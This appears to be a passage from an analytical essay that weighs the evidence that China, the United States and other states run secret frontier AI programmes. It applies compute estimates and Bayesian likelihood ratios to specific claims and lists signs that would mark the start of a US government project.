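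China had about 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, or fewer if the last two rows overlap. A secret run of Grok 4's size would have used 8% of that for 100 days, which the state could surely have arranged. Keeping pace with OpenAI's research would have taken nearly half of the total permanently. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu would then have had to share the rest with every other user in the country, and somebody would have noticed them falling behind.

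Instead, they kept releasing strong models through 2026. A likelihood ratio of about 0.2 therefore seems reasonable for a separate Chinese fleet that matches OpenAI's, and about 0.95 for a single large run.

### The gap between public models

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch combined the results of many tests into one index, and most of the leading Chinese models it covered were open-weight. The House committees found that near-frontier performance was one reason American companies were adopting Chinese models.

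Outsiders can only test the models a developer lets them use, so the gap doesn't show how good China's unreleased models are. A Chinese company might publish one model and keep a better one for itself or for the state. Alibaba, for example, has published the weights of many Qwen models but withheld those of some of its strongest. Public scores can also exaggerate a model's ability if its developer trained it to do well on popular tests.

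However, the seven-month gap does help to show how much a hidden programme would have to achieve. If it used the same methods as China's companies but more computing power, and computation doubled every four months, it would need about 3.4 times (2^(7/4)) as much computation as the best Chinese company to match the American public models. American companies' in-house models have also been two to four months ahead of their public ones. Matching those would mean making up about ten months in total, which would take nearly six times as much computation as the Chinese company used.

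A Chinese state model could therefore be ahead of everything else in China and still be worse than a product anyone in America can buy. The probability that such a model exists might be around 5%. The probability that China has one ahead of every company in the world seems to be below 1%. Both figures are judgements, and they depend on the Chinese government not having discovered a much more efficient method that its own companies don't know about.

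### Claims that China has a state project to build general AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI). One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied that the commission's long report gave hardly any evidence of such a race. Helberg could be right that Chinese companies want to build AGI, since DeepSeek openly says it does, but that doesn't show that the state is running its own project.

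William Hannas and his colleagues at CSET argue that China is backing several routes to general AI, including brain-inspired systems and robots that learn from the physical world, and that Americans overlook these because they concentrate on language models. One example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with state support. But the institute publishes its research, and nobody has shown that its methods produce better general systems than commercial language models.

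A third source is forecasting in the form of a story. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the Chinese government brings its leading researchers together in a huge data centre beside a nuclear power station. Such details are what the forecasters thought might happen, though people sometimes repeat them as fact.

Chinese policy documents suggest different priorities. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mostly aims to get factories, hospitals and government offices to use AI. The Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) concludes that Beijing wants "control of the full AI stack", from chips to applications. A government with that aim would want to make its own chips and models, but it wouldn't necessarily keep the models secret. A public plan is also weak evidence against a hidden programme, since no government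 would announce one there.

China seems to have a secret project in a closely related field, chipmaking equipment. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chip-printing machine. Some of them had worked for the Dutch manufacturer ASML, and recruits used false names inside the site. Reuters' sources compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The prototype hadn't yet produced working chips, so China was secretly trying to catch up with ASML. The report shows that the Chinese state can hide specialists as well as equipment, though journalists learned of the project within a year of the prototype's completion.

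Chinese defence experts have also worried about being behind in AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022, and many of the writers feared that the PLA was behind the US military. The writers may have been hoping for bigger budgets, and the articles are now old.

### Israel

Israel has the best-documented case of an intelligence agency training a language model on secret data. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was building a model from intercepted Palestinian communications. Existing models handled formal Arabic well but were poor at the dialects spoken on the phone. Reservists who worked for American technology companies helped build Unit 8200's model. A former official said the training data came to about 100 billion words.

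Training a model on 100 billion words of Arabic takes relatively little computation. If those words make 150 billion tokens and the model has 70 billion parameters (the real size isn't public), training takes about 6 × 10²² operations, or six times the product of those two numbers. Eighteen H100s could do that in 100 days. Grok 4's training took about 8,000 times as much computation.

The model may well be better than any company's model at interpreting Palestinian phone calls, so it is a plausible example of a narrow system that is ahead in one field. Israel has plenty of capable specialists, but many of them work for American companies, and a frontier programme would need more chips and electricity than a country of ten million people could easily spare.

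### Britain and France

Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. If researchers gave up the whole machine for 100 days, it could just about repeat GPT-4's training run. The Ministry of Defence opened a Defence AI Centre in 2022 to help the armed forces adopt AI. London has many people who know how to train a frontier model, but the best-known group, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. The AI Security Institute already gives the British government early access to American models, which is much cheaper than competing with them.

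France is keener on independence. Its defence ministry set up an AI agency, AMIAD, in 2024 and has bought a classified supercomputer called Asgard. It also has an agreement to use models from the French company Mistral AI on French infrastructure. Mistral has the necessary specialists but far less hardware than its American rivals. It said it trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on about 3,000 H200s, 2% of the number of chips in the Grok 4 calculation. A secret French military model would be exempt from the EU's disclosure rules, but AMIAD could more easily make a government variant of a Mistral model than train its own.

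### Russia

Russia has secretive institutions and a long history of military research, but it lacks chips. The largest supercomputer that the technology company Yandex announced in 2021 had 1,592 Nvidia A100s, equivalent to about 500 H100s. Western sanctions have since made it difficult to buy more, although smugglers supply some. Many programmers also left after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Russian bank T-Bank built its language models on Alibaba's Qwen. Russian agencies can do the same for military purposes, and a small team could do it without outsiders noticing.

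### Hardest to detect and hardest to sustain

The ranking below is for a programme that tries to stay ahead of every company, with 1 as the hardest. It includes the United States for comparison.

| State | To detect | To sustain | Main difficulty in sustaining it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 5 | Taking chips from its own companies |
| Russia | 2 | 1 | Chips and specialists |
| Israel | 3 | 2 | Chips and electricity |
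| United States | 4 | 6 | Hiring specialists away from companies |
| France | 5 | 4 | Chips and money |
| Britain | 6 | 3 | Chips, and specialists who work for American firms |

China ranks first because a secret programme there would be the hardest to detect. The government controls the press, publishes little about its spending and can give orders to the companies that own the chips. The order of the middle rows is debatable. Israel, for example, is good at keeping military secrets, but a gigawatt data centre would be conspicuous in such a small country. It would be easier to hide in the United States, which has many similar buildings.

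Every state in the table could fine-tune an open-weight model in one guarded room, and the tests for chips, electricity and spending would probably not detect it.

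## Testing a particular claim, step by step

Judging a particular claim means combining the evidence from behaviour, chips, people and money, which is easiest with odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence gives new odds, which convert back to a probability. For example, odds of 1 to 99 are a probability of 1%.

1. Write the claim down with an actor, a capability, a lead and a date.
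2. Find the first person who made it, and read what that person actually said.
3. Choose a starting probability.
4. List what outsiders should be able to see if the claim is true.
5. Check each channel: official behaviour, chips and buildings, people, and money.
6. Estimate how likely each result would be if the claim were true and if it were false, and divide the first number by the second.
7. Multiply the starting odds by these ratios, and allow for results that share a cause.
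8. Write down what would change the answer.

Listing the expected signs before checking for them is important because it is easy to decide afterwards that the claim predicted whatever turned up.

### "At least two years ahead of every company"

Suppose somebody says in December 2026 that a US agency has a general model at least two years ahead of every company's. The comparison has to include models that companies keep in-house. The claim then means that the agency, or a contractor working only for it, already has a model about as good as the best one any company will have in December 2028.

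None of the online versions of this claim originated with a witness. The Lemmy user argued from military history, and the Reddit author from a television interview. People would be about as likely to post such arguments whether or not the model existed, so the posts have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

For illustration, this example starts with a probability of 5%. That is generous, because a few per cent seemed reasonable for a hidden model with any lead at all, and this claim is about a lead of two years. For a two-year lead, an agency using the companies' methods would need 64 times their computation. If OpenAI is using 3.5 million H100e for research at the end of 2026, the agency would need 224 million, about 11 times as many as chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. For the claim to be true, then, the agency must have far better methods that nobody else has found. Readers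 know this before they check any evidence, so it is a reason to start below 5% rather than another ratio to multiply by.

If the claim is true, officials should be less eager for company models, and there should be signs of the chips, specialists and money the programme uses. The table gives a range of ratios, all of them judgements, for what outsiders have found instead. The low figures are for a programme that owns its chips, hires specialists away from companies and lets defence leaders know about the model. The high figures are for a programme with a good cover story.

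| Evidence | No good cover | Good cover | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials buy company models and want new ones quickly | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| No fleet or gigawatt site has turned up without an owner | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| No group of leading specialists has disappeared | 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 |
| No credible insider has come forward | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| No large gap has appeared in public spending | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
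| All five multiplied | 0.008 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

The high figure for money is 0.8, twice the ratio for a programme that matched OpenAI's computing, because an agency with much better methods might need fewer chips. The NSA's use of Mythos doesn't have its own row because it is part of the same official behaviour as the Pentagon's purchases.

With the midpoints, the odds fall from 1:19 to about 1:161, a probability of 0.6%. The low figures give 0.04%, and the high figures give 3%.

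### One cover story can defeat several tests

Multiplying the midpoints assumes that a programme which escapes one test is no more likely to escape the others, which is probably wrong. An agency could weaken all five tests at once by hiding its programme inside a cloud company. The company would own the chips, run the buildings and employ the researchers. The agency would pay for everything through a large contract for ordinary computing, and only a few officials would know the contract's real purpose.

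A simple way to allow for this is to split the claim into two versions, one with a good cover and one without. If both are equally likely at the start, the combined ratio is the average of 0.008 and 0.58, or about 0.30. The odds become 1 to 64, a probability of 1.5%. That is two and a half times the probability from the midpoints, using the same evidence and individual ratios.

About 99% of the remaining probability belongs to the version with a good cover, so the result depends heavily on how common such covers are. If only one secret programme in ten had a good cover, the combined ratio would be about 0.07 and the final probability 0.3%.

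The starting probability has an even bigger effect:

| Starting probability | Tests independent | Tests partly dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic: 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Illustration: 5% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Believer: 50% | 11% | 23% |

The evidence should move a believer from even odds to less than one in four. But the believer's final probability is still about 75 times the sceptic's, even though they agree on every ratio.

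New evidence could change the result considerably. Well-documented testimony from an insider, with a ratio of 100, would raise the probability from 1.5% to about 61%. A gigawatt site on federal land that no company acknowledged owning might have a ratio of 10, which would raise it to 13%. The most useful evidence against the claim would be a reliable account of who rents the big cloud companies' chips, because it would test the version of the claim that the other evidence hardly addresses.

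### When missing evidence counts

Most of the evidence in the worked example comes from searches that found nothing. As with the absence of leaks, the likelihood ratio for such a search is roughly the chance that it would have missed a real programme. The ratio is 0.1 for a search that would find a real programme 90% of the time and 0.85 for one that would find it 15% of the time.

Missing evidence counts against the claim only if the programme would probably have left a trace, somebody looked in the right place, and whoever looked would have told the public what they found. A foreign intelligence agency probably wouldn't.

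If a leak would make a reader more confident that a programme exists, the absence of leaks has to make them at least slightly less confident. A reader who counts a leak as proof of the programme, but takes the absence of leaks as proof of its excellent security, is no longer testing the claim.

A believer can usually explain each failed prediction. They might say that no chips are missing because the agency rents them, no researchers have disappeared because they are still on a company's payroll, the budget has no gap because the company is paying, and Hegseth wants the latest commercial models because nobody has told him about the secret one. Any of these could be true, but each is an extra assumption that makes the whole story less probable. If each has a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, all four have a one-in-sixteen chance, which reduces the original 5% to 0.3%. A single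 cover story that explains all four failures is more plausible than four separate explanations all being true, so the calculation above gave it a 50% chance.

If a believer assumes perfect secrecy, every likelihood ratio becomes 1, and nothing an outsider could find or fail to find would lower the probability. The claim may still be true, but it can't be tested, so a lack of contrary evidence doesn't support it. Sceptics can make the same mistake by dismissing every leaked document as a forgery. It helps to ask either side what they would expect to see by a particular date if they were wrong.

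### Two claims with different verdicts

In March 2026 several websites reported that the Pentagon was building its own models. The most natural precise reading is that the Pentagon was pre-training a general language model and would soon be using it. The original source was Cameron Stanley's remark about bringing several language models "into" government-owned environments.

Suppose that a reader who has seen only the headlines thinks the claim is 20% likely, which is odds of 1 to 4. Stanley's wording seems about half as likely from an official who is training a model as from one who is installing somebody else's, so its ratio is 0.5. The Pentagon then replaced Claude with ChatGPT and Grok, and no home-made model had appeared by December. That outcome might have a ratio of 0.1. The odds fall to 1 to 80, or about 1%. (These numbers are judgements too.)

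The claim is therefore very probably false as of March 2026. The armed services have built chatbots on other developers' published models, but that is a much weaker claim. The stronger claim could become true later if Congress pays for the "training core" that the Pentagon has requested.

Testing the claim that agencies use models unavailable to the public leads to the opposite verdict. Stated precisely, the claim is that in spring 2026 at least one US agency was using a general model that no member of the public could buy. Suppose a reader starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Axios' two sources on the NSA's use of Mythos might have a likelihood ratio of only 5, since unnamed sources are sometimes wrong. An official later told the Associated Press about tests on secret systems, and Defense One reported that NSA analysts were losing access to the next version. Together, these reports might have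 a ratio of 20. Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives 100 to 1, or about 99%.

This claim is almost certainly true, but it is almost no evidence that a government has a model two years ahead of the public ones, because Anthropic trained Mythos and the public could buy nearly the same general ability within months. The claim also needs a date, because the gap was so short.

### What a government project would need

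People who want the US government to lead the development of advanced AI have described in some detail how it might do so. Much of what they propose would be visible to outsiders.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. He didn't think the government had to nationalise the companies, and suggested their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

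Another chapter of *Situational Awareness* describes the security he thinks such a project would need. The data centres would have no connection to outside networks and would be guarded as well as the most secure military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for secret material. They would be constantly monitored and have less freedom to leave.

Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared the essay with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technical forecasts he examined had come true or were on course. But the companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. It had also loosened its export controls on chips. Aschenbrenner's deadline is still a year or two away, so it is too early to say he was wrong. A reply, *an ai manhattan project is not inevitable*, treats his premises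 about computing and military competition as plausible but argues that a government takeover need not follow.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its first recommendation. All 12 members approved the report. They wanted Congress to give the government money and authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the higher of two priority ratings for national defence. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before all others, so a large DX order for AI chips would delay deliveries to commercial customers, some of whom would probably complain.

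Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI and national security, interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*. Everyone it asked agreed that the project would use too much energy to hide from foreign governments. Intelligence specialists ruled out spreading the computers over several states because the links between sites would be too vulnerable. A government less worried about attacks on those links might still spread the computers out.

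Gladstone thought the Department of Energy was the most likely owner, but most of the specialists doubted that the government could run the project well day to day. Gladstone therefore expected a partnership with the AI companies. In 2025 the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure, and Gladstone thought the project would cost significantly more than that each year. Private investors would provide much of the money and share the profits from any models that were safe to sell. Gladstone also wanted "no-year" funding, which an agency can keep after the fiscal year ends.

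It suggested building new data centres far from cities, partly because town records and public information requests could reveal sensitive details. It also suggested setting the servers back from the walls so that nobody outside could pick up their electromagnetic signals, which would require a larger building than usual for the same number of chips.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* also proposes a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to approve or stop the training of new models. Creating the board would presumably require a law, though Congress could put the details in a classified annex.

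### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other leaders include Emil Michael from the Pentagon and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

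The name matches an order Trump had signed five days earlier, which told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* points out that the technology did not change with the terminology. Without knowing about the order, a reader could easily take the name and the choice of chairman as signs of a secret AI programme.

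The Force coordinates federal policy. Clayton said it had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government's role should be. Under its charter, it is also meant to review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and to suggest better responses "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. These accounts don't mention the Force having chips, a budget for training models or the power to take over a company's model. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* states that it will not be a research laboratory.

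Its clearest offshoot by December was a Justice Department task force, announced on 5 November. That group coordinates investigations and prosecutions involving AI and is the department's main contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

A government might set up such a committee whether or not it had a secret model, so its creation has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Its report will be more useful. The 120 days end on 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. If the report recommends that the government train its own models, that would be the first official step towards a state project and would suggest that the Force's leaders didn't think one already existed.

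### Signs to watch for

These signs would help an observer notice the start of a US project. The dates for researchers, mergers and buildings assume that the project starts work by the end of 2028, roughly when Aschenbrenner expected.

| Sign | When to check | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Force recommends government training of models | About 1 February 2027 | Report not yet due |
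| Congress pays for the Pentagon's "training core" or provides no-year money for training | 2028 budget request, due in early February 2027, and later spending bills | The $46 billion request has stalled |
| AI chips get a DX rating | Every quarter, in official notices and chipmakers' accounts | Recommended in 2024 |
| An order makes a company hand over weights, staff or chips | Any time, in court records and company filings | Hegseth threatened to use emergency powers in February 2026 |
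| Leading companies merge their research under a government contract | By the end of 2028 | No merger by May, according to Dubach |
| Hundreds of leading researchers move to one guarded site | By the end of 2028 | No such group publicly identified |
| Builders plan a remote gigawatt site with no named user | June 2026 to June 2027, for use by December 2028 | No such site publicly reported |
| An order stops a release while officials keep using the model | Every major release | The June order stopped Fable 5, but parts of the NSA lost access too |
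| Congress creates a board that must approve training | From January 2027, when the new Congress meets | Proposed in 2025 |

A forced transfer of a company's weights and engineers would be the strongest sign, with a ratio of perhaps 50, because a government that only wanted to use a model would hardly need the people who trained it. A DX rating might have a ratio of 3, since the Pentagon could use one to get ordinary AI purchases delivered sooner. A remote site might have a ratio of only 2, because companies also build in remote places and sometimes don't disclose their tenants' names. These ratios are judgements about whether a project is starting, not about how good its models would be.

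Restrictions on staff are also ambiguous. Gladstone cites reports that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports. This might indicate state control, but a company could also do it to protect its trade secrets.

Positive signs can depend on one another, just as failed searches can. One emergency order might stop a release, move engineers and redirect chips in the same week. An observer should treat these three signs as one large piece of evidence, because multiplying a separate ratio for each would exaggerate their combined strength.

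Most of these signs would appear only if the project needed Congress, the courts or the cooperation of several companies, and officials who cared most about secrecy would try to avoid all three. The first clue might then be a cloud company adding capacity much faster than its known customers would need, and outsiders might need several quarters of accounts to notice. Congress could speed this up. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the newly elected Democratic majorities will investigate the big technology companies' recent conduct. If they do, the hearings could make public some contracts that journalists would otherwise have to sue for.
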